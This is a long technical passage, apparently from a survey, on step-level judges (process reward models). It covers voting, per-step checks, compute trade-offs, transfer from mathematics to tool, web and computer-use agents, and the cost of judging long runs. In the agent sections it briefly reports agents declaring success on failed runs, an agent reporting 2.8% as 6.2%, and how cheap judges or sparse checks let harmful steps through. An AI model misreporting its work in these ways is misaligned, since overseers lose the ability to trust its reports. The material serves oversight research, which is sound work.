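A second look can lower accuracy because the judge may reverse a correct verdict. Suppose a judge evaluates 70 of 100 steps correctly. If it then corrects 6 of its 30 mistakes but reverses 8 of its 70 correct verdicts, it ends up with 68 correct. Training on good critiques probably makes such reversals less common.

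Khalifa and colleagues also compared second looks with independent critiques at the same token budget, using two and four rounds or samples. The two performed about equally well, though independent critiques were sometimes slightly better. This test measured how well the judge chose among finished solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about scoring steps.

### Several critiques and a vote

Judging each step several times has improved scores by varying amounts. Xiong and colleagues had the larger StepWiser judge assess each step eight times and took the majority verdict. This raised its ProcessBench score by 2.0 points with the above-zero labeling rule, 1.3 with the ratio rule and 2.2 with the combined rule. GenPRM gained about 5 points from averaging eight critiques per step.

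Pandit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from voting. They sampled 32 sets of step labels per solution from gpt-oss-20B at low effort, then simulated votes among 4 to 16 of them. The score stayed close to that of a single sample and well below that of the same model at high effort. They argue that checking a solution is a sequential task, so time to think about each step helps more than many rushed judgments. But they tested voting only with this model at low effort.

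This seems to conflict with Khalifa and colleagues' finding that sequential and parallel scaling performed almost equally well. One possible reason is that gpt-oss-20B was designed to work at several levels of effort, whereas ThinkPRM had to continue after it had finished. Planning a long critique from the start may be more useful than extending a short one.

### Why votes may change little

Voting works well if the judges' errors are independent. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

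0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

But five critiques from one model are not independent. If the model always misjudges the same 30% of steps, a majority vote among the five critiques is still right only 70% of the time.

Voting can also fail to improve accuracy when the critiques vary. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the steps and 45% of the time on the hard half, which again averages 70%. A vote of five raises its accuracy on the easy steps to 99.9% but lowers it on the hard ones to 41%. Overall accuracy stays at about 70%, because voting reinforces whichever verdict the judge gives more often.

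Xiong and colleagues suspect that voting adds little because a judge has only two possible verdicts. Voting can still pick a solver's right answer when it appears only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are all different. But a judge's wrong verdicts are all the same, so voting usually picks the wrong one when the judge is right only 30% of the time.

Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning made StepWiser's verdicts very uniform, so voting has little random variation to remove. A developer can check this by sampling several critiques of each of some labeled steps. If most errors are shared by all the critiques of a step, more votes won't help.

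### A separate check of each step

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, compared voting with separate checks. They used ProcessBench, where the average solution has 7.56 steps, so one critique per step costs roughly as much as eight critiques of the whole solution. The judges are reasoning models without any training as judges:

| Judge | One critique of the solution | Eight critiques, with a vote | One critique per step | Eight critiques per step, with votes |
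|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Separate checks scored 0.8 to 3.9 points higher than voting for every judge. They also helped models that weren't trained to reason at length, raising Qwen2.5-32B's score from 45.0 to 60.0. Combining separate checks with votes worked best but took about 60 critiques per solution.

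Some of the advantage may come from the difference in questions, because the judge of a whole solution had to identify the first wrong step, while the separate checks only required judging whether one step was correct. The same number of critiques may also use different numbers of tokens.

False alarms add up when each step is checked separately. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it accepts an error-free eight-step solution only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. This may be why separate checks lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on grade-school problems from 83.9 to 80.3.

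Adding votes to the separate checks raised that score to 86.6. If votes cut the false-alarm rate per step from 5% to 1%, the judge would accept the error-free solution 92% of the time. Small improvements in the binary verdicts on single steps can therefore matter a lot for a whole solution.

Checking each step separately also fits MONA's rule against hindsight. Kim and colleagues gave the judge only the steps up to the one it was assessing, so nothing later could influence the verdict.

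### Returns on agent tasks

There is less evidence for agents, but it is more favorable to repeated judging. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of judgments WebArbiter sampled on WebPRMBench from 1 to 32, pairwise accuracy improved moderately and best-of-N accuracy improved considerably more.

Small gains in pairwise accuracy produce larger gains in best-of-N accuracy. If errors were independent, raising pairwise accuracy from 90% to 92% would raise best-of-N accuracy from 66% to 72%.

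The tree search by Koh and colleagues also gained 8.5 points of task success when it averaged 20 sampled judgments per page instead of using one. Averaging has an advantage over voting here because it produces finer scores. If four of five critiques approve one action and three of five approve another, a majority vote approves both, but the average ranks the first action higher.

These gains come from choosing among web actions or pages, which is a different task from labeling steps in mathematics as correct or incorrect. They don't show whether a web judge would do better with 32 short judgments or one long one.

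### More attempts or better judging

A system could instead use the same computation to make more attempts at the task. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice for problems with a definite final answer. One option is to generate many solutions and take the most common answer. The other is to generate fewer solutions, have the same model critique each one several times, and keep the solution with the highest average score. The results are about final answers, not the value of single steps.

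They measure cost in units of one solution:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. For judges fine-tuned to write critiques, λ is set to 2. Eight solutions with four critiques each then take 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units of computation, enough to generate 72 solutions for a majority vote.

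Leaving out the cost of the critiques reverses the result. With 32 critiques per solution, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each solution and its critiques cost 65 units, and at equal cost majority voting did better until the budget was fairly large. The table shows how much more computation judging needed than majority voting:

| Model and problems | Computation to match majority voting | Best reported gain | Computation for that gain |
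|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The MATH results come from only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems. The general pattern is more convincing because it appears across several models and problem sets. Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions on MATH, while judging could still pick out a correct answer that few solutions reached.

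Better judges lower the crossover point. Fine-tuned judges needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that prompted judges did to reach the same accuracy. The models in the table are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact crossover points are probably out of date.

Once judging is worth the computation, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of critiques per solution. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution to C^0.39, where C is the total computation. With 16 times the computation, the best split would have nearly five times as many solutions and about three times as many critiques of each.

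Kim and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about judging, but they made a different comparison. Reasoning judges that chose among 8 solutions beat direct-scoring judges that chose among 64 by 4.3% to 6.6%, with similar or less total computation. These results are averages for three solvers on seven sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. The direct-scoring judges often stopped improving or got worse as the number of solutions grew, because each additional solution gave them another chance to overrate a wrong one.

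The two findings are compatible, because a reasoning judge can be a better use of computation than a classifier and still do worse than a majority vote. Its advantage over classifiers was especially clear on programming problems, where majority voting is also harder to use because two correct programs rarely have identical text.

The refund agent can't refund the kettle eight times and take a vote on the results, but it can propose several next steps and choose the most common one. This is a useful baseline for any judge of steps. If the judge can't beat it with the same amount of computation, the developer should use that computation to generate more proposals instead.

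StepWiser's search shows that judging can lead the solver to make more attempts. On MATH problems, the judge trained with the combined rule raised the solver's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.3%. The solver kept about 661 tokens per solution and discarded another 426 that the judge had rejected, so it wrote about 1.8 times as much as it did without a judge, not counting the judge's critiques.

### Spending more on difficult steps

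Several results suggest that extra judging helps most on hard problems. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, separate checks lowered the score on grade-school problems by 3.6 points but raised it by 7.3 points on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. In Singhi and colleagues' experiments, judging beat majority voting by up to 30% in relative terms on the hardest level of MATH. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's advantage over a classifier came mainly from harder problems, and suggest matching the amount of judging to the difficulty.

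A simple way to save computation is to stop a vote once the result is certain. In a vote of five, the judge can stop as soon as three critiques agree. If each critique is independently right 70% of the time, this takes 3.9 critiques on average instead of 5 and gives the same verdicts. At 95%, it takes 3.2. The developer could use the saved computation for a longer critique of the steps where the votes were split.

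Agreement is a poor guide, though, when the critiques share an error. If the first three all count 45 days from April 5, the vote stops and the misread delivery date isn't caught. A developer can guard against this by also considering how much harm a mistake would do. A long critique is worth running before telling a customer that it is too late for a refund, even when the first few short ones agree, but usually not before looking up an order.

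## Moving judges from mathematics to agent tasks

Researchers developed most step judges on written mathematics, where the problem and the earlier steps contain almost everything a judge needs. An agent's step also changes something outside the text, such as a file, a web page or a customer's order, and the step's value depends on that outside state.

### What the text of a step leaves out

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and copy the images and text files among them into a backup folder. The agent finds the files and proposes a copy command that gives a file's path. This matches the request and would work on most computers, but the copy tool in this environment accepts only files and folders in the current directory, and the agent is in a different one. The right step is to change directory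 first, although that copies nothing. To recognize this, a judge has to track which directory the agent is in and apply the tool's rules.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports two related problems with judges of agents that write code to analyze data. In one run, the agent tried to draw a 5.5-kilometer risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The code ran and saved the map without the zone, but a judge marked the step as correct. In another run, the agent tried to load a dataset to see its structure and got an error because it had guessed a name that didn't exist. Judges trained on mathematics often gave such steps low scores, even in runs that reached the right answer.

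A false statement in a proof is nearly always a bad step, but a failed request can be a quick way for an agent to learn how a database is organized. Fan and colleagues label some of these steps neutral. Qiu and colleagues score a correct step 1, an error the agent can fix after feedback 0.5, and an error that leads to a dead end 0. On this scale, the refund agent would get 0.5 for looking up a mistyped order number and 0 for sending the money to a stranger's card. A mathematics judge doesn't need to learn the difference between these two kinds of error, because a solver can always cross out a wrong line.

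Evidence about a step can also arrive late. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* points out that the next screenshot usually shows whether a click worked, but later actions may be needed to show whether it was the right thing to click. Eventual success doesn't show that the steps were good, either. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which software agents passed the tests for a task. In 10.7% of them, the agent's process was poor. For example, it retried blindly, repeatedly broke working code, or skipped checks.

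### ToolPRMBench: choosing between two tool calls

ToolPRMBench contains 984 choices between a right and a wrong tool call. The judge reads the tool descriptions, the history and both calls, so guessing would score 50%. The cases come from four older benchmarks, and Li and colleagues produced the wrong calls in two ways:

- **One step at a time:** a model proposes a call at some point in a correct run. If the proposal differs from the reference call, it becomes the wrong option.
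- **Whole runs:** a model attempts the entire task. If it fails, a language model with access to a reference solution finds the first wrong call and writes a correction. BFCL and ToolSandbox use this method.

A call that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 vote on whether the reference call really was better. They kept the cases where all three agreed it was, discarded those where all three agreed it wasn't, and had people check some of the rest. People agreed with the labels in 96 of 100 randomly chosen cases that had passed the vote.

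Li and colleagues also trained three judges from Qwen3-4B, using 542 cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. They kept another 445 for testing, including all the cases from GTA and ToolTalk. These numbers add up to 987, three more than the stated total. The first judge learned to give only the answer. The second learned to write a short critique before answering, by imitating critiques from GPT-5-mini. The third was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice.

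| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| **Trained for mathematics or the web** | | | | | |
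| Llemma, 7B | 41.5% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 29.7% | 69.4% | 36.9% | 67.0% | 50.8% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| **Qwen3-4B trained on tool calls** | | | | | |
| Direct answers | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Imitated critiques | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
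| Reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The judges trained for mathematics or the web average 49% to 53%, about the same as guessing, but their scores on single benchmarks are often far from 50%. The Qwen2.5-Math judge chose the right call in only 29.7% of the GTA cases. This is too far below 50% to be chance, so the judge must have been systematically biased toward the wrong calls.

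Their mathematics or web training may not have caused the low averages, because Qwen3-4B also scored 49.4% before any training as a judge. General ability matters, since Qwen3 models without judge training scored 43.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 63.0% at 14 billion.

Li and colleagues also tested several of the models in search, having them choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Models that scored higher on ToolPRMBench generally helped the agent more, and those that scored below 50% often made it perform worse.

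### Where the trained judge's lead comes from

The judge trained by reinforcement learning has the highest average, 3.5 points above Claude Haiku 4.5. This lead comes from BFCL, where it scored 86.4% and the three proprietary models scored 41% to 46%. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0% and the proprietary models average 84% to 85%. The proprietary models also lead on GTA and ToolTalk, neither of which was used to train the judge, although GPT-5 leads on GTA by only about three cases out of 118.

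BFCL supplied 243 of the training cases, so the judge could learn conventions such as the rule about copying files. This is useful to a developer whose agent uses the same tools, but it is weak evidence that a 4-billion-parameter judge understands tool use in general better than GPT-5 does.

The proprietary models GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing on BFCL, which is puzzling because both helped filter the labels. That should raise their scores, since they had already judged correctly every case that passed unanimously. Perhaps many BFCL cases entered the benchmark after split votes, or the models changed their verdicts when the prompt changed. Either explanation would make the BFCL comparison less reliable, and therefore the trained judge's overall lead less certain.

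The filter could also have inflated the two models' scores on GTA and ToolTalk. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not vote, beat the trained judge on both, so the filter probably isn't the whole explanation.

### How training changed judgments of unfamiliar tools

The next table gives separate averages for the two benchmarks that supplied training cases and the two that didn't. The last column shows the relative change from untrained Qwen3-4B on the two that didn't.

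| Training | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk | Change on GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 64.9% | – |
| Direct answers | 62.7% | 51.6% | −20.4% |
| Imitated critiques | 70.4% | 56.0% | −13.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% | +21.8% |

All three judges improved greatly on the familiar benchmarks, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning also improved on the new ones. Li and colleagues conclude that imitation encourages overfitting and that reinforcement learning produces more robust judgments.

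Results for web judges complicate this conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues trained WebArbiter's base model by reinforcement learning alone, it got worse on two of three unfamiliar sources, while imitating o3's critiques helped on all three. The difference may come from how each method changed the judge's reasoning. Qwen3-4B could already reason at length, and reinforcement learning rewarded whatever reasoning led to the right choice. The critiques Qwen3-4B imitated were only two to six sentences long, so imitation may have replaced good reasoning with something shorter. WebArbiter's base, Qwen2.5-7B, wasn't a reasoning model and had more to gain from imitating a strong model.

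The ToolPRMBench comparison doesn't isolate the effects of the algorithms either. Reinforcement learning started from a judge that had already been fine-tuned, so its result reflects both stages.

Developers can also create training cases for a new set of tools by inserting mistakes into correct runs, without collecting new ones. Li and colleagues had a model do this with runs from GTA and ToolTalk. On GTA, training on these cases improved both the direct-answer judge and the one trained by reinforcement learning by more than 22% in relative terms. On ToolTalk, the direct-answer judge got slightly worse and the other barely improved. Invented mistakes probably help only when they resemble the ones agents make.

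### From written solutions to data analysis

Judges move from mathematics to some tasks more easily than to others. ThinkPRM was trained on critiques of mathematics solutions, yet Khalifa and colleagues found that it beat classifier PRMs by 8 points on physics problems and 4.5 on programming problems. As in mathematics, a judge can check most of a physics or programming solution by reading it.

ThinkPRM did less well with the data-analysis agents that Qiu and colleagues studied. They had a large Qwen3 model make several attempts at each task in DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, and used different judges to choose one attempt. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct final answer:

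| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 33.1% | 36.9% |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 29.6% | 24.0% |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1% | 40.9% |

None of the judges trained on mathematics beat a majority vote. The two Qwen2.5-Math judges, which are classifier PRMs, chose worse when they had more attempts to choose from. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which write critiques, improved slightly with more attempts. This suggests that the ability to reason about a step transfers to agent tasks better than a learned score does, although the judges also differ in base model and training data.

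Qiu and colleagues trained their own judge, DataPRM, on more than 7,000 data analysis examples. It can run code to inspect the data before it scores a step, so it could open the deforestation map and notice the missing zone. A version that only reasons in writing reached 38.9% with 16 attempts. Running code and using the three-level scale therefore added 2 points, less than half the gap between that version and GenPRM. Most of DataPRM's advantage over the mathematics judges seems to come from training on data analysis. Its lead over a majority vote is smaller, about 13 of the 450 tasks.

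### From one set of websites to another

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter both learned from action pairs in Mind2Web. Web-Shepherd's best-of-N accuracy fell from 73.7% on Mind2Web to 25.5% on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, where guessing would score 20%. WebArbiter's fell from 89.5% to 70.2%. WorkArena doesn't seem harder in itself, because GPT-5 did slightly better there than on Mind2Web.

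Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In the first, the agent has to create a milestone, and the "Issues" link on the current page leads to the milestones. WebArbiter chose that link, while Web-Shepherd chose a detour through "Project information", which looks like a more typical first step. In the second, the agent has to find a particular merge request, a proposal to combine two versions of the code. WebArbiter chose a search, while Web-Shepherd chose to open one of the requests on the page, though nothing showed that it was the right one.

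Zhang and colleagues picked these examples to show WebArbiter's strengths, but the examples fit the wider results. Web-Shepherd checks an action against a list of subgoals, so opening any merge request can look like progress. WebArbiter first derives criteria from the task and the current page, which made it much more accurate on unfamiliar sites.

### What seems to transfer

General reasoning ability and the practice of stating explicit criteria both seem to carry over to new tasks, but a learned sense of what a good step usually looks like does not. That learned sense left Web-Shepherd performing close to chance on WorkArena, and the direct-answer tool judge scored well below 50% on GTA.

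*GPRM* supports this view with a judge trained only on mathematics. The judge checks every step against the same explicit questions, including whether the step is consistent with earlier ones. In failed runs from a text game, a simulated shop and research tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version found the first error 54.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1 and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt. Because the GPT-4.1 methods used different instructions, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training from that of the questions. *GPRM* also doesn't establish whether the judge would help an agent complete more tasks.

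Even a judge that reasons well needs facts about the environment. It can't deduce from general knowledge that a copy tool rejects paths or that a shop's refund tool acts on whichever order is open. A general model may be able to use these facts if they are in the tool descriptions or the prompt. If they appear only in the tool's behavior, the judge needs examples, earlier error messages or permission to test the tool.

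### Longer runs and newer agents

ToolPRMBench's histories are short by current standards. Li and colleagues limited prompts to 2,048 tokens during reinforcement learning, including the tool descriptions, the history and both calls. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SeekJudge* that computer-use agents' runs have grown from tens of steps to hundreds.

Wan and colleagues built a harder test, CUAStepBench, from 278 tasks in 177 applications. People checked all 5,634 steps and labeled only about 500 as incorrect. The best system, which combined DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, found 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were errors. An agent trained on these verdicts would lose credit for about as many correct steps as incorrect ones. But Wan and colleagues deliberately favored hard cases by keeping runs whose outcome their own system could not clearly determine.

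Long runs make it harder for a judge to find the relevant evidence. When Wan and colleagues gave a judge the decisive screenshot and added more and more screenshots from the same run, its verdicts got worse. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data did not have this effect, so the problem was competing evidence more than length. Their system therefore turns the run into a short text timeline. One model uses the timeline to pick a screenshot and asks another model a specific question about it. This questioning raised the F1 score for finding wrong steps from 38.7 to 45.7.

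Like web judges, judges trained on a narrow set of computer tasks can fail to generalize. SE-WSM-7B was trained on tasks in the Chrome browser. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports that this judge scored 54.9% on CUARewardBench, a benchmark of important actions labeled good or bad across ten kinds of desktop software. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 55.8% with the same prompt.

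The prompt can greatly change what a judge accepts. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 accepted 92.3% of the good actions and caught 61.6% of the bad ones with one prompt. With a second prompt, it accepted 64.8% and caught 86.0%. Overall accuracy was similar (77.7% and 74.9%), but a judge using the first prompt would let through far more bad actions. The better prompt depends on which mistake does more harm.

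Newer and stronger models still have trouble with long runs, at least when they judge the final outcome. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on computer runs of up to 100 steps. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The most common error was accepting a failed run in which the agent had declared success, and judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Training on mathematics does little to prepare a judge to check such claims, because a written solution is itself the work being judged. When an agent says it has sent a refund, the judge has to check the payment record.

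## The cost of judging every step of a long run

A judge can reread the five-step refund run at every step at almost no cost. Computer-use agents now take hundreds of steps, and in runs that long, rereading the history accounts for most of the cost of judging.

Suppose each of T steps adds c tokens to the history, counting the agent's message and the reply. The judge reads c tokens to score the first step, 2c to score the second, and so on:

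c + 2c + … + Tc = cT(T + 1)/2

With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the judge reads 10.1 million tokens in total, about 50 times the length of the finished 200,000-token run. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

The figure of 2,000 tokens is realistic for agents that work from screenshots. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents on live sites and notes that 30 steps with all their screenshots can exceed 64,000 tokens.

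If the judge guides a search, the total number of tokens also grows with the number of proposals it scores at each step. Scoring five per step takes about 50 million tokens. The agent rereads its own history in much the same way, so even a judge that scores one proposal per step roughly doubles the compute for a run if it uses the same model as the agent.

### The bill at current prices

The next table shows the cost of judging the 100-step run with a 1,000-token critique of each step. The prices date from late November 2026 and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5* pages and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list.

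| Judge | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the run | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $84.80 | $7.98 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $84.80 | $9.96 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $21.20 | $2.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 or $0.50 | $0.50 or $2.50 | $4.18 | $0.62 |

Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which happens after step 50 in this run. Without caching, the second half of the run therefore accounts for 93% of Haiku 5.5's cost.

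These totals leave out the judge's instructions and assume that critiques are short and that all four models divide the text into the same number of tokens. Providers also charge the output price for a reasoning judge's chain of thought, which can be several times longer than a short critique.

### Caching the shared history

The judge's input at step 60 is mostly the same text as its input at step 59. With prompt caching, the model's provider stores the processed text and charges less when the next call begins with the same text.

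Over the whole run, the judge reads 200,000 new tokens and cT(T − 1)/2 = 9.9 million cached ones. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the run costs as much as 0.2 + 0.99 = 1.19 million full-price tokens. Fable 5.2's cached tokens are cheaper still, at $0.20 per million, or one-fortieth of its normal price.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the first reading of a text costs 1.25 times the normal price if the text is stored for five minutes, and twice the normal price if it is stored for an hour. Assuming the five-minute rate applies to Fable 5.2, the run costs $1.98 for cached text, $2.00 for new text and $4.00 for critiques. Critiques are now half the bill, and lengthening them from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens would roughly triple it to $23.98.

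Caching doesn't affect accuracy, because the judge still reads everything. But it works only if the shared text comes first and stays exactly the same, so the prompt should put the task, the rules and the history before the step being judged. Deleting old screenshots or rewriting the history between calls loses the discount, as does waiting ten minutes for a program to finish when the cache lasts five. OpenAI offers cache lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours.

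Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the length of the run. A 500-step run would fill the one-million-token limit of Anthropic's recent models and cost about $80 to judge with Fable 5.2, ten times as much as the 100-step run. Caching is especially useful in search, where all the candidates at one step share the same history. Judging five candidates per step in the 100-step run would cost at most about $40, compared with $424 without caching.

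### Other ways to cut the bill

The next table shows several other ways to save on the same 100-step run, with Fable 5.2 as the main judge. Each judgment again includes a 1,000-token critique. The single pass still includes a critique of each of the 100 steps, while the judge of chunks writes 20 critiques and the periodic judge writes 10.

| Method | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
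| Judge every step | $84.80 | $7.98 |
| Merge every five steps into one chunk | $17.60 | $3.18 |
| Judge after every tenth step | $9.20 | $2.58 |
| Judge all steps in one pass at the end | $5.60 | $5.60 |
| Judge every step from a summarized history | $19.52 | $8.30 |
| Use Haiku 5.5 first and Fable 5.2 for a fifth of the steps | $21.78 | $3.80 |

A developer who isn't yet using caching should start with it. It saves more than 90% without making the judge less accurate or its scores less detailed, which each of the other methods can do.

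### Judging less often

If the judge runs only after every k steps, it reads

cT(T + k)/(2k)

tokens. For k = 10, this comes to 1.1 million. Each check produces one verdict on the ten steps since the last one, or on how well the run is going.

Merging steps into chunks saves money in the same way, but each chunk can cover one part of the task, as in StepWiser. For example, a chunk could be all the clicks that fill in one form. The developer needs a way to find the chunk boundaries, though, and every step in a chunk gets the same score.

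A judge can give every step its own label in a single pass over the finished run, as in AgentProcessBench. This is probably somewhat less accurate than checking each step separately, because Kim and colleagues' judges did better that way. The judge also sees how the run ended, so its scores can't serve as overseer approval under MONA, and it finds mistakes too late for anyone to prevent them.

### When a harmful step falls between two checks

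In the refund run, the chance of success was 0.70 after step 2 and 0.95 after step 5. Running the judge only at those two points would show a gain of 0.25, but not the loss of 0.35 when the agent misread the date or the gain of 0.40 when it corrected itself. If training then gave steps 3 to 5 equal credit for the gain, the agent would become more likely to misread dates.

Checking only some steps of a live run delays the discovery of mistakes. If the judge checks after every tenth step, the agent takes an average of 4.5 more steps, and at most nine, between a harmful step and the next check. If the agent can undo the mistake, the developer loses the work that followed it. If the mistake can't be undone, as when the agent has sent money to the wrong card, the check comes too late to prevent the harm.

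Checks at regular intervals are therefore a poor safeguard against irreversible actions. The developer can also add a check just before each of these actions. At step 60 of the example, one extra judgment by Fable 5.2 costs about $1 without caching. That is cheap protection against a wrong payment, provided the program can recognize which actions need a check.

### Summarizing the history

The judge could read a short summary of the early steps and only the latest steps in full. In the table, a model writes a new 4,000-token summary after every ten steps. The amount of text per judgment then stops growing, so the total cost rises in proportion to the length of the run.

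At 100 steps, using summaries saves nothing over caching alone, because writing and caching them costs as much as they save. At 500 steps, it costs about $41 instead of $80. A run that exceeds the model's context limit has to be shortened in some way.

The main risk is that the summary omits evidence the judge needs. Yang and colleagues tested what a web agent, rather than a judge, needs to remember. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning lowered its success rate by 9 to 24 points on three benchmarks, and removing short text messages about what each action had done lowered it by 5 to 8 points. Keeping two recent screenshots instead of one gave no consistent benefit and increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours.

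These results suggest keeping a text record of actions and their effects and dropping most old screenshots. But a judge has to check the agent's claims, so it may need those screenshots even if the agent doesn't. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read a research abstract reporting a 2.8% improvement and then told the user it was 6.2%. A summary based on the agent's account could repeat the wrong figure.

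Their system, the Universal Verifier, selects evidence instead of summarizing it:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, using one call per screenshot.
3. For each criterion, the system keeps only the few most relevant screenshots.
4. A model analyzes these screenshots and scores the run, giving them priority over the agent's claims.

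A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, but 47 were relevance ratings, which a smaller model can do in parallel. This pass reads each screenshot once, so its cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. Reading all 200,000 tokens of the worked example this way would cost about two cents with Haiku 5.5, plus the cost of the instructions and ratings.

The Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1% of failed runs in one set of human-labeled runs and 8% in another. WebVoyager's judge, which reads up to 30 screenshots together, accepted 45% and 60% of them. Switching that judge to GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, reduced these rates to 10% and 28%. But it then rejected 44% of the successful runs in the first set, up from 24%. The Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of successful runs in both sets.

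Selecting screenshots explains only part of this advantage. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement during development to better criteria. Their system judges finished runs, so its results don't show how well the selected screenshots would work for scoring each step separately.

### A cheap judge backed by an expensive one

In a cascade, a cheap judge scores every step and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. The relevance pass in the Universal Verifier is similar, except that its small model selects evidence instead of giving verdicts.

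A cascade can save less than expected because the expensive judge has to read the whole history of each doubtful step. In the worked example, Fable 5.2 judges only 20 steps, but without caching the cascade costs $21.78, nearly three times as much as using Fable 5.2 with caching for every step. With caching for both judges, the cascade costs $3.80. That figure assumes that the expensive judge's cache survives between its calls, which is less likely when doubtful steps are rare.

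The expensive judge can catch only the harmful steps that the cheap judge sends to it. If the cheap judge sends 70% of harmful steps and the expensive judge catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 63%. The cheap judge confidently approves the other 30%, so a better expensive judge wouldn't catch them. A developer can estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of confident approvals to the expensive judge. The expensive judge should also check every irreversible action.

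### Training a small judge to copy a large one

Distillation trains a small model on a large model's judgments. It costs money at the start, but each later judgment is much cheaper.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each of their agent's runs succeeded. A typical training run needed 43,200 of these judgments, which cost about $545.50 in total, or 1.3 cents each. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's labels and written reasons for 12,500 runs. At the same price per judgment, those labels would cost about $158. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the small judge would save that much before the first training run was a third complete, not counting the computation for training and running the small judge.

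The small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs. The table compares agents trained with each judge:

| Judge in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
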